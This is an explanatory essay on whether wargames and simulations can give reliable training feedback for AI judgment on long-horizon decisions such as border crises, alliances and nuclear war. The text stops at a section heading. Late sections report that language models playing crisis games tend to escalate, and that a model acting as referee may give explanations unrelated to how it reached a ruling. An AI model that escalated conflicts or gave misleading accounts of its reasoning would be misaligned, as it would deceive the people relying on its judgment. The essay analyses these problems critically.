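# Can decisions made in games and simulations supply reliable feedback for long-horizon AI judgment?

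## Why people look to games for feedback on long-range decisions

A long-horizon decision, such as going to war or joining an alliance, is a choice whose main effects appear only after many further steps, often years later. People get better at most things by trying, seeing what happens and adjusting, but a long-horizon decision provides little feedback to adjust to. Since the 1820s, armies have dealt with this by having officers play games about hypothetical wars, and governments, businesses and political scientists have taken up the practice. More recently, people have proposed training AI models on the choices human players make in such games, or letting the models play and rewarding them when they do well.

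Suppose a neighbouring state has moved two brigades up to a disputed district, and a government has until evening to respond. The government can send troops to the border, or keep them in barracks and ask a third country to mediate. It sends the troops. The neighbour stops, and after a month it pulls back. Three years later the border is quiet, but the neighbour has signed a defence pact with a larger power and bought a great deal of artillery.

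It is hard to tell whether the cabinet's decision was good. The cabinet waited three years for this much evidence and may have to wait ten more for the rest. Some of the result was luck, since a patrol got lost in fog on the second night and nobody fired. Some of it was due to other people, such as the neighbour's finance minister, who warned that the treasury could not pay for a war. The crisis happened only once, so there are no other outcomes to average. Nobody will ever see what mediation would have brought, which a grader would most want to know because a good decision here means one better than the alternative.

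Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards for what it does, call part of this trouble the "credit-assignment problem". *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) gives the standard account, in which the outcome depends on a long run of earlier choices and the learner gets no information about which of them deserve the credit or the blame. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) raises the same difficulty for current language models that work through many steps but are rewarded only for the final answer. The cabinet also made dozens of smaller decisions after the first one, and the quiet border is the result of all of them together.

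### Tasks that come with an answer key

Most of these problems don't arise in mathematics and programming. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, notes that checking a mathematical answer against the known result, or running a code patch against its tests, gives a clear pass or fail. A developer who can check the result doesn't need to show the model how to reach it, because the model can train on repeated attempts that are each graded.

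According to *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards work best when they are easy to observe, correct, and dependent on a state the learner can see. Board games, simulators and rule-checked mathematics meet all of these conditions, unlike the border crisis, which meets none. Scale AI, which has its own training environments to promote, calls this gap "verification asymmetry" in a talk abstract, *New Frontier of AI*. The abstract contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decision-making, where checks are weak or come late.

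There is no sharp line between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. Finding out whether a software patch works may require a resource-intensive end-to-end test. *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026) describes a large middle ground of "soft-verifiable" work, in which a judge has to apply a list of criteria because no script can settle whether the result is right.

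Forecasting also lies in between. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. They hid everything published after each question's date and rewarded the model according to what then happened. They tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179.

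So a model can be graded against real events if someone waits for the outcome, but the waits in this experiment ran from days to several weeks. The method also grades only predictions, so it can score an answer to "Will the neighbour withdraw by 1 June?" but not to "Would mediation have gone better?", because the second question never resolves.

Games appear to supply this missing feedback. Officials can play through a crisis in a morning, sending troops and seeing how it ends, then replay it that afternoon and call a mediator instead. *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us* (2021), from the German defence institute GIDS, also gives an older reason to use games, which is that learning the same lessons from war itself does appalling harm.

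The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), which openly aims to revive wargaming in the British forces, describes a five-month game that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905 about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The army reworked its plans years before it needed them. This is the feedback people hope for, but it concerned shipping, which someone with a list of vessels might have worked out without a game. Counting ships could not settle whether Britain ought to fight in France at all, which was a question of judgment.

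A game returns a result quickly because its designers or its referee supply the result. In a board game, the reward correctly reflects the rules, under which checkmate is a win. The score in a border-crisis game can show just as reliably that the government's side won, but it doesn't show whether a real neighbour would have backed down. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters, and much of the dispute about games stems from this.

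### Strategy games, wargames and simulations

A strategy game, such as chess or Risk, is one that players win mainly by planning and choosing well against opponents under set rules. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* warns that the makers of commercial board games aim for fun and fairness and may base their rules on little analysis. Militaries have used such games anyway. On the morning Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Joint Staff called Mark Herman, designer of the board game *Gulf Strike*, and by three that afternoon he had people playing a version adapted to the crisis.

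In this report, a wargame is an exercise in which human players make decisions for opposing sides in a scenario, under rules, and face consequences within the game, but definitions vary. *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, requires human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what players do. Markley's *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (2015), written for the US Army War College, calls only for a structured, facilitated discussion among experts that will inform later decisions, and does not mention an opponent. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, co-wrote a strict academic definition, then assembled an archive of old games and found that the definition did not fit much of the material.

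A crisis simulation is a wargame about political and military decisions in a confrontation, usually with teams representing governments. The border crisis could be played as one. In a computer simulation, by contrast, a program runs a model of something like combat or supply forward in time. The two are often combined, with people choosing the moves and a program calculating the losses. NATO Allied Command Transformation does not count an event as a wargame if a program also makes the choices.

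A computer simulation can run many times with small variations, whereas a wargame is slow and no two runs are alike. But a wargame has human players, and Ruhnke, a designer of board wargames, observes that "humans tend to make good simulators of humans". In the border crisis, this helps with the neighbour's cabinet, which is the hardest part to write as code.

### One turn of a wargame

If the border crisis were played as a crisis simulation, staff would generally begin by briefing each team on its goals, the history of the quarrel, what it may do in a turn and how long it has. NATO Allied Command Transformation also recommends a practice turn, because it assumes that many players will not have read the papers.

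The teams go to separate rooms. In the government's room, the player acting as defence minister wants to send all the troops, the foreign minister wants to wait for the mediator, and an analyst writes down the argument. When time runs out, the team submits its move, which is to send one brigade to the border, call the mediator and make no public statement. Meanwhile, the neighbour's team has written its own move.

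Adjudicators then decide what each move achieves, using fixed rules, their own judgment or a mix of the two. They might announce that the brigade arrived a day late and that the neighbour's patrols have drawn back two kilometres. The next turn starts from that result and may be set an hour or a year later. At the end of the game, and at the end of each day in longer games, everyone meets for a debrief on what they did and why.

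Adjudicators can play a very large part in a game. In the Sigma games of 1964, senior American officials played through escalation in Vietnam. According to Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a working group met daily for two weeks and sent recommendations to a "cabinet" that included the national security adviser and the head of the Air Force. A control team decided how well the bombing worked, how American opinion moved and how the North Vietnamese government responded, which were the things the officials most needed to know about the real war.

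Organisers run wargames either to teach the players or to answer a question. In NATO Allied Command Transformation's terms, people learn *through* the players' decisions in a teaching game and *from* them in an analytic one. Most games do a little of both, but Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to pick one as the main aim. The choice affects how useful the records are afterwards. In a teaching game, the staff may steer events towards the intended lesson, which makes the players' moves weaker evidence of what they would have done without steering. In an analytic game, the designers decide from the start what data they will collect.

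### Demonstrations, comparison labels and outcome rewards

An AI system could use a record of play in several ways, which differ mainly in who judges what is good.

A demonstration is a recorded human choice that a model learns to imitate. In the border crisis, it would be the briefing the government's team received and the order the team wrote. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to respond to the briefing with that order. The model also learns the team's mistakes, so the quality of the training depends on who plays.

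How much a model can learn from a game also depends on the notes taken. Sponsors of recent American defence games have mostly received polished summaries, according to Schneider of the Hoover Institution, while reports in the 1960s drew on stenographers' verbatim notes. If a summary omits the argument between two ministers, it loses most of what a model would need to copy.

A comparison label is a judgment that one decision is better than another. For example, two teams might play the government in a game, one sending the brigade and the other waiting, and a retired ambassador might read both plans and prefer the second. A developer can train a model on such preferences directly, or use many of them to fit a reward model, which learns to predict the judge's verdict on plans the judge has never seen. The reward model's output then serves as the reward for training the main model. This partly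 gets around the missing alternative, because the ambassador compares both options on paper. But no event has tested the ambassador's opinion, and *What Broke & Why* warns that a neural network acting as judge can be fooled.

An outcome reward is a score computed from how a game or simulation ends. The border game might give points for holding the district, avoiding war and keeping allies. The model plays the government's side many times, and training makes the choices from high-scoring games more likely and those from low-scoring games less likely.

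*Explorer-Zero* (2026) explains that in mathematics and code, the score can come from a deterministic verifier, a program that always gives the same result for the same attempt and doesn't rely on a learned reward model. A border game with fixed rules could have such a program too, but it would be checking decisions against the designers' opinion of how borders work.

Wargames with human players also produce few outcomes. Schneider's best-known series of crisis games took three years and involved 580 players in about 115 teams. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on over forty times as many questions as there were teams in that series. Large numbers of outcome rewards therefore have to come from computer simulations or AI players, and both lose some of the human behaviour that made wargames attractive.

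### Internal, external and ecological validity

Researchers judge a game's findings by several standards that are easy to confuse. One is internal validity, the degree to which a study shows that one thing caused another within the study. Researchers usually establish it by varying one thing at random. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes the crisis game those 115 teams played, in which chance determined whether a team's nuclear command system was open to cyberattack and whether the team could attack the other side's. If the groups then behave differently, the cyber weakness is the likely reason.

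To keep every run alike, the designers allowed each team only one move per scenario, included no opposing team, and used no complex adjudication. Records from such a game could serve as demonstrations, but they don't include the consequences of the teams' moves, so they can't be used to compute an outcome reward.

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings and times. Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the same game with NATO officers and with officers in South America, who were more willing to strike early at the enemy's nuclear forces. Someone who saw only the NATO sessions could have mistaken those officers' reluctance to strike early for a trait of soldiers in general.

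Ecological validity now means the degree to which a study's setting and task resemble the situation it is meant to inform. For the border game, that covers who is playing, what they know, how tired they are and what they stand to lose. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it much more narrowly, for the correlation between a cue that an observer can perceive and the thing in the world that the cue points to (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*).

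*The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* uses the example of guessing a stranger's age. If grey hair is closely correlated with age, it has high ecological validity as a cue, whether or not the person guessing considers it. In the border crisis, Brunswik would ask how closely troop movements correlate with an intention to attack. Later writers confused the term with his separate idea that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Here the term has its later meaning, resemblance, as it usually does in writing about wargames.

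Holleman and colleagues would rather drop the term "ecological validity", because researchers seldom explain by what criteria a study resembles "the real world". The complaint is fair, and researchers can answer it by naming the respect in which a game is or isn't like a crisis. Even a game that copies the cabinet room down to the telephones might produce a finding that holds only for the six people who played it.

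People who argue about games disagree mostly about how closely games resemble crises and how far their results carry over. Some, including Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider in *Wargaming for International Relations research* (2022), hold that wargames reveal how people really decide, even in events too rare or too well hidden to study directly. Sceptics answer that game results mislead anyone who treats them as evidence about the world. They would use games only to refute a bad theory or raise something nobody had thought of, a smaller role described in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016). Others want models to learn from human play, simulated outcomes or both, because they think games can train judgment where no answer key exists. Scale AI partly agrees, but wants agents to learn by interacting with realistic environments rather than by imitation.

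## The case that games show how people really decide

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued by internal mail at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, about whether crisis games were worth running. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprints the exchange. Levine had doubts, and Jones answered some of them. Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, thought that games, unlike solitary analysis, could get two groups of people to misunderstand each other without anyone having planned it.

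### Two rooms

Schelling defined a game by how it divides knowledge, so a game can do without maps or dice. It needs at least two "separate decision centers", and neither can listen to the other's planning, see all of the other's intelligence or know directly what the other has decided.

An analyst who writes out the border crisis alone has to play both sides. If she has the government send a brigade as a warning, she can't forget that it is a warning when she writes the neighbour's reply. In a game with the two teams in separate rooms, the neighbour's team sees only a brigade on the road. It may take the brigade for the first of three and bring up its artillery, which the government's team may then take as proof that an attack was coming all along. Nobody wrote these misreadings into the scenario. Schelling counted misperception, bargaining, dares and intimidation among the things that "just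 cannot be done by a single person". A team that plans together has the same problem as the lone analyst, because its members share what they know.

He also compared a scenario to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The person who drew it can't tell how hard the face is to find, because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else. Similarly, the designer of the border game might mention on page six of the briefing that the neighbour's treasury is nearly empty. The designer has to give the briefing to players to find out whether a cabinet would notice this and realise that the neighbour can't afford a long war.

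*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a similar case from a crisis game with 580 players. The designers mentioned a port in the disputed region only in the players' booklets and never drew attention to it. Many teams still wrote the port into their aims. American players in particular struggled to see why a state would go to war over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic asset. The designers probably would not have learned this from the booklet alone.

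That series had no opposing team, so Schelling would not have called it a game. It could show what players notice in a scenario, but it could not produce a misunderstanding between two sides.

The misunderstanding between the two teams is genuine because nobody scripted it, but real governments might misunderstand each other in other ways or not at all. How closely the game matches reality depends on how well the players stand in for the people they represent, which Levine questioned.

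Cold War crises also suited the method unusually well. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) notes that two adversaries mattered far more than any other country, so a control team could play the rest. High stakes and short deadlines also moved decisions from the normal policy process to the highest officials. A decision about an alliance, which may pass through dozens of offices over several years, is much harder to simulate with two teams.

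### Why players take a game seriously

Separating the teams achieves little if the players don't take the exercise seriously. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) try to explain why players often take wargames seriously. Both were analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy.

Perla and McGrady argue that readers of fiction at first believe everything on the page, then sort out what is made up through a slower mental process. Readers do less of this sorting when they can't act on the information. In one experiment they describe, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or one that made the result seem uncertain. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to answer whether Washington was the first president, although they knew that he was. Perla and McGrady admit that the experiment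 "doesn't prove much".

A player, unlike a reader, has to act on the story. The designers supply the opening situation, and the players create the rest by what they do and say. If a brigade blunders into a firefight, the player who sent it has to explain that to the rest of the cabinet, out loud and in character. Perla and McGrady call this "story-living". They think it makes players feel some of the emotional burden of command, and that this "synthetic experience" helps them in later crises, even ones that look quite different from the game.

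This is mainly a theory of how games change people. It supports treating games as evidence of how people decide only if players who feel responsible choose more as they would in office, which seems plausible. According to Schneider and colleagues, Schelling found that participants came to see a game as real, or as something that could be real. But Perla and McGrady describe a mixed record even for games used as preparation. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, while a game the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

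A game can also feel real to its players when its scenario is inaccurate. In June 2001 former governors, health officials and security officials played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. Nunn later told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. He may have been right about that, but the players' distress was partly a response to an inflated infection rate.

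Perla and McGrady also worry about what designers leave out, which they call "the sanitary fantasy". A game about the Iraq war would probably have included alliances, insurgents and electricity supplies, but not American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because the designers would not have wanted to imagine it. Yet the abuse changed how the Arab world saw the United States. This is a serious gap for long-horizon decisions, because an event nobody thought to include may affect the result more than anything the players discussed.

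### Wargames compared with surveys

Political scientists who want to know how people would act in a crisis often run a survey experiment. They give people a short description of the crisis, change one detail for half of them, and ask what they would do. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames have more ecological validity than this. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, sets out their four grounds:

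- Wargames absorb people more than other methods do.
- Expert players are closer to real decision-makers than a typical survey sample is.
- Players argue with one another, as real advisers and leaders do.
- Players face the consequences of their own decisions.

There is some evidence that people pay more attention to a scenario in a game than in a survey. Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to players in an online version of their game and to people taking a survey, then asked both groups questions about it. Among the players, 97.5% answered correctly, compared with 73% of the survey group. However, someone can understand a crisis well on paper and still behave differently in a real one.

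In the same series, one player who pushed for using nuclear weapons reported being overruled by the team and impeached as head of government. A survey would have recorded that player's preference for a nuclear strike but not the group's decision to stop it.

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied expert players through declassified records of games that senior American officials played during the Cold War. The players included McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who also took part in real crises where nuclear use was possible (Ludvik, 2019, *Article Review 120*). Another official, John McNaughton, knew the games that Schelling had developed a few months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the crisis, McNaughton said that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Few people have been able to make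 that comparison, so his remark carries some weight. But it is one man's impression of how the two felt, and it doesn't show whether officials made the same choices in both.

The fourth ground is the weakest. Players who make a bad decision in a game usually face only an announcement from the adjudicators and some embarrassment in front of colleagues, and the 580-player series did not include the announcement.

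Lin-Greenberg and colleagues define ecological validity as the extent to which "behavior under test conditions mirrors real-world behavior". That requires more than similar settings and tasks. Their four grounds mostly describe the setting and the players, so concluding that the behaviour matches too takes a further inference. They recognise this and ask other researchers to test that inference.

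Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, admires the article but cautions that wargames could be more realistic than surveys and still not realistic enough to support claims about real leaders. She writes that it is "still a leap" to assume that players would think as policymakers do when a decision might destroy cities and kill millions of people.

### The shortage of other evidence

Supporters of wargames can argue that, for some questions, no better evidence exists. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, since only one side had the bomb in 1945. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) opens with a remark by Sir Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, that nobody has data from after 1945 on what happens once nuclear weapons are used. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call this the "0-n problem", where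 *n* is the number of cases available to study.

Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Schneider and colleagues had no database of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems to consult, and governments would probably classify the details of any that occurred. Records of old wargames can be easier to get. Ludvik explains that American censors tend to withhold facts about weapons but release the players' arguments, because the decisions are hypothetical. A historian may therefore be able to read how officials debated a nuclear strike in a game even when the minutes of a real debate are still classified.

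Without games, researchers on these questions rely largely on theory, simplified mathematical models of how people choose, and surveys, often of students or the general public. A transcript of experienced officials arguing for a day looks valuable by comparison.

A scarcity of real data is a reason to collect evidence from games, but it doesn't make that evidence more accurate. It also makes the evidence harder to check. Nobody can compare nuclear choices in games with choices in nuclear wars, because there are no such wars. Tecott advises using wargames where real data are scarce and avoiding them where such data are readily available. Real data are readily available for many long-horizon decisions. States have signed alliances, bought weapons and imposed sanctions many times, and historians can follow what happened for decades afterwards.

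### Reasons and predictions

People who hold this view mainly want to learn from a game how and why players made their decisions. Panda and Reddie suggest that a game might show, for example, which intelligence reports a player ignores, or whether working in a team makes people more or less aggressive. They consider the debrief essential because players explain their thinking there.

Pauly read the records of 26 games from 1958 to 1972 to find the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. A tally of final moves would not have shown these reasons. According to Ludvik, players cited fear of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of any military need in nine, concern for reputation in eight, ethical reasons in three and precedent in one.

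However, extracting reasons from a transcript takes judgment. Ludvik finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one 1972 game, players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited conflict and that they feared escalation. Pauly classified the passage under deterrence, but Ludvik thinks it might also belong under military need.

Players may also act on reasons they don't put into words. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games at RAND in the 1950s in which mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists held back. If players can make a moral choice without moral language, as the title suggests, researchers who search for ethical talk will undercount ethical motives.

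Most people who hold this view avoid promising forecasts. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues tell designers to "strive for realism, not prediction", and recommend wargames for explaining why something happened. Tecott finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because a game that reveals what causes people to act as they do should also help to predict, at least probabilistically, how they will act next time. Researchers who repeat a well-designed game many times should be able to revise their estimate of how one factor affects behaviour.

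She seems right about behaviour. But we can correctly predict that the cabinet will send troops to the border without knowing what effect the troops will have or whether sending them is wise. Whether the neighbour signs a defence pact three years later, for example, depends on its own politics, the larger power and luck, and in a game the designers or adjudicators have to supply most of that.

Training an AI system to make good decisions would therefore require more than the lifelike choices these writers claim wargames produce. A demonstration is worth imitating only if the choice was good. For a comparison label, someone must judge which of two decisions was better, and a candid explanation of each doesn't rank them. An outcome reward treats the result of the game as a guide to real results, and Lin-Greenberg and colleagues warn against that kind of prediction.

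Panda and Reddie make a related objection to games in which language models are the only players. They think it is a category error to treat wargaming as a search for the best strategy, because wargames exist to study human thinking. They would rather use AI systems to write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's likely responses, and sort the notes afterwards.

The records might be better suited to training a model to predict what officials would do, so that it could play a neighbouring country's cabinet in other games. Lifelike mistakes are useful for that purpose. Getting enough records would still be a problem, because Perla and McGrady warn that it is hard to record what happened in a role-playing game and why, and hard to explore what other decisions would have led to.

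They also point out that people can make decisions only in real time. The border game can jump ahead three years between turns, but its players experience only a lunch break and learn of the neighbour's new defence pact from a sheet of paper.

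## The case that game results mislead, or serve only to expose faults

Robert Levine, who criticised crisis games in 1964, had played in them himself, according to a RAND memorandum on the institute's games. The memorandum also lists William Jones, who defended the games against Levine, among the main contributors to the series. Levine's objections went further than those of most later sceptics. According to *Crisis Games and RAND*, he doubted that games were much use even for suggesting hypotheses, the one use that many critics still accept.

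### Invented history and stand-in people

When a game is set some years ahead, its designers have to invent the events that lead to the crisis. For the border game, they might have to invent an election in the neighbouring state, a failed trade deal and a murdered governor to give the two brigades a reason to move. Levine called this "ersatz history". He thought it biased games when combined with "ersatz people", meaning players who don't share the characteristics of the officials they represent. A colonel who plays the neighbour's finance minister has never had to find the money for the neighbour's army. If he ignores the state of the treasury, a researcher cannot tell whether the real minister would have done the same, whether the colonel doesn't care about budgets, or whether the invented election made money look less pressing.

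Levine also worried that players come to treat a plausible scenario as a probable one, because they have lived through that future and no others. Added detail makes this worse, because each new event makes the story easier to picture but less likely. A scenario that depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, will happen only about 3% of the time. Officials who spend two days repelling an attack through a mountain pass may go home and fortify the pass. Perla and McGrady count a player's absorption in the story among the strengths of wargames, but that absorption could also lead to the mistake Levine worried about.

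His remaining objection concerned the people who read about the game afterwards. If a result appears in words that could pass for a policy conclusion, Levine wrote, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read". Suppose the report on the border game records that the neighbour withdrew after one brigade arrived. A minister who reads only the summary may miss any caveats and conclude that one brigade is enough, although five people in a conference room decided on the withdrawal.

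Jones answered the charge of invented history by proposing that designers start from the newspapers of the day and change only the weapons. His examples were the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, both of which he expected to last until about 1970. He did not claim that such games were perfect for planning future forces, but he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war, and he knew of no other that gave him even this limited confidence.

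Both quarrels did last, but by 1970 Israel had fought the war of 1967 and held the Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan Heights, and army officers had seized power in Greece. A game set in 1970 and built from the newspapers of 1964 would have had the right enemies but put the front lines in the wrong places. That may be good enough for choosing equipment, which was Jones's purpose, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular decision in 1970 would be wise, since that depends on who holds what. Starting from a real situation also doesn't answer Levine's other objections. The players are still stand-ins, and readers may mistake a scenario taken from the news for a forecast even more easily. Two decades later, Jones's *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985) described such games as an organised way to examine certain problems, a description that makes no claim about how good the answers are.

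Some designers have since used invented settings instead. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a "trilemma" in which designers must trade off a realistic setting, engaging play and usefulness for analysis. The designers of the crisis game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems put analysis first, so they used no real countries. People are unlikely to read such a game as a forecast about a real neighbouring country, but players also can't draw on what they know about one.

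### What players know about themselves

Stephen Downes-Martin, then a professor at the US Naval War College, gave the problem of stand-in people a psychological basis in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2009). He cites research on intelligence failures which found that people are often unaware of their own reasons for acting. Even introspective people with an incentive to be accurate can't estimate how they would have behaved with different information. Wargame players seem to have to do just that, because they know that no brigades are moving and must decide as though they were. Downes-Martin concludes that people's decisions in a game don't reliably indicate the decisions they would make outside it. He adds that players have no experience of nuclear war or a major war with China that would let a designer assume the problem is absent.

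It is debatable whether research on self-prediction applies to games. Someone who tells an interviewer "I would send a brigade" is making a forecast, whereas a player who argues with colleagues for sending one, under time pressure, is making a decision, even though the brigade is imaginary. If games absorb players as fully as Perla and McGrady believe, the research is less relevant to games.

The same research raises an objection to debriefs that is harder to answer. Supporters of wargames value the reasons players give, but players can't report what influenced their decisions if they don't know. Downes-Martin still wants players to explain how they read each piece of information and which options they rejected. He would also change the information and compare the resulting decisions, which is safer because it doesn't depend entirely on players' insight into themselves.

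Players misjudge their expertise too. Downes-Martin cites the finding that people in the bottom quarter for competence tend to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. At one event, some players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more novel concepts. Hardly anyone can be an expert in a new idea, so a game about one mostly shows how novices mishandle it. If ministers in the border game use patrol drones badly after first hearing of them that morning, the drones may still be a good idea.

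Downes-Martin is even more doubtful about people who play a foreign government. Few can think like decision-makers from another culture, expatriates may have political agendas, and many who know the country can't get a security clearance. If the government's own officials play its side in the border game, he would accept their reading of the neighbour, even if wrong, as one that the real government might reach. He would not trust the neighbour's team in the same way, since its members are probably the government's officials too. Schelling valued games because teams in separate rooms can misunderstand each other, but on this argument only the misunderstandings of the team playing its own government are worth studying.

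### Games that look valid

In October 2017 Downes-Martin chaired a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts. Its members were experienced wargamers, including Perla. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) proposed that the opposite of a valid and useful wargame is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker" into choosing badly. An obviously bad game does little damage because nobody acts on it, but a polished game with senior players and a wrong result can leave a government worse off than if it had never played. The group's definition of a game's utility allows for negative values.

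Half the group studied how games can mislead people. They took three risk factors from the physicist David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in fields where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment precisely. The group found all three in wargaming, but noted that they don't prove anyone has cheated. Sponsors can create the first two. The third is a problem even when everyone is honest, because a different result in a second run doesn't show that the first was wrong.

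The group's working definition of validity does little to solve this problem. It requires that the sponsor's aims suit a game, that the staff run the game as designed, that the reporting be honest and complete, and that the sponsor accept the game as valid. The group calls these conditions necessary but insufficient, and a game could meet them all while its players behaved nothing like real officials. If a developer used them to select records for training an AI system, the records would be honest, but the decisions in them might not be good or even realistic.

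### Games played by language models

Later sceptics have raised similar worries about games in which language models play, referee or both. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured, evidence-backed argument, which outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only as stress tests of AI systems that might influence decisions.

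Matlin names five ways in which these games fail, and the border crisis can illustrate each of them:

- Decision laundering makes a choice look like a finding. A defence minister who has already decided to send troops has some models play the crisis, then informs the cabinet that the simulation recommended it.
- Adjudication opacity leaves nobody able to check a ruling. The model acting as referee announces that the brigade arrived a day late, and the explanation it gives may have little to do with how it produced the ruling.
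- Role collapse occurs when models stop acting as the separate people they represent. The neighbour's general and its finance minister agree by the second turn and start to sound alike.
- Escalation-through-adjudication makes a crisis worse without any player choosing to. The government orders its brigade to halt ten kilometres from the border, and the referee reports that a patrol has shot two of the neighbour's soldiers.
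- Failure of strategic imagination narrows the options. The models trade threats, troop movements and offers of talks for ten turns, and the neighbour never thinks of signing a defence pact with a larger power.

Human games can go wrong in most of these ways. Levine feared that readers would mistake a game for a policy conclusion, and human referees can also dominate a game. Language models worry Matlin because their words determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the simulated world. If a model has learned to predict that border disputes turn violent, it may order a patrol forward as a player and then, as referee, report that the patrol came under fire. The same learned pattern has then shaped both the order and the outcome, but the outcome looks like a fact.

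It isn't clear what evidence could go into the safety case. Matlin holds that ordinary benchmarks are not enough. If the safety case must include a comparison with real events, requiring it would in effect ban the nuclear games that governments most want to run. That might be the right policy, but it would be hard to apply only to AI, because nuclear games with human players couldn't meet the same requirement.

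*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) calls for similar restraint with simulations of whole societies. One of its conditions is that nobody should simulate a population without that population's participation, and a hostile cabinet is unlikely to participate.

In recent experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, language models played out a nuclear crisis against each other. Panda and Reddie regard the results of such games as data on language models, not on the people who would fight a real war. They therefore call it a category error to use wargames to search for the best strategy.

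Panda and Reddie dispute the reply that models' play should reflect human judgment to some degree because the models learned from human writing. They argue that the writing is a skewed sample. The classic books on nuclear strategy explore threats and resolve, and few authors have dealt with how to end a nuclear war early or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. The public record used to train a model would therefore contain many more threats than doubts. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation of why models escalate, but concede that nobody knows much about how a model weighs such material.

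The charge of a category error has less force against someone who wants to train an AI adviser. That person wants to find the best moves and may not mind if the adviser thinks nothing like a minister. But the neighbouring state in the game still has to behave like a government, because an adviser that plays against a language model learns which moves work on a language model.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds other ways models differ from human players. They hold no grudge against the facilitator, they don't forget as people do, and they draw on more information than the best-informed official. Cohen also doubts that they will ever handle a matrix game as a professional would. In these games, players argue for what their moves should achieve. Designers could reduce some of these differences, such as by giving the model fewer documents. Forgetfulness is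 harder to imitate because, as Cohen points out, it is unclear what people forget and how much.

Cohen also observes that professional designers care more about how a game unfolds than how it ends, and that the ending may mean less than the play that led to it. This weakens the case for training models with outcome rewards, which are based on the ending.

### Why a failure counts for more than a success

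Most of these writers still think games are useful for finding faults. Downes-Martin argues that a wargame follows a single path through an enormous number of possible combinations of decisions, so it "can never provide evidence for something, only against".

Suppose a government plans to respond to any border crisis by sending one brigade, calling the mediator and saying nothing in public. In one game, the neighbour's team takes the silence for weakness and seizes a bridge, so the government learns one way its plan can fail. If the team backs down in another game, the government learns only that the plan worked against the five people playing the neighbour that day. This is why Downes-Martin wants the opposing side to have the best possible chance of winning.

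"Never" is too strong, though. A plan that would fail in one crisis out of four has only about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of getting through ten independent games without failing. Ten games without a failure would therefore be evidence that the plan fails less often than that, provided the games were a fair sample of the crises the government will face, which they almost never are. Ten runs of one scenario, with players from the same staff college, are closer to one test repeated ten times than to ten independent tests. A failure is informative even without a fair sample, because one misreading shows that people can misread silence.

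Good judgment is even harder to certify than a plan for a situation someone has described, because it requires a person or an AI system to do well in situations that nobody thought to put in a game.

### Failures that come from the game itself

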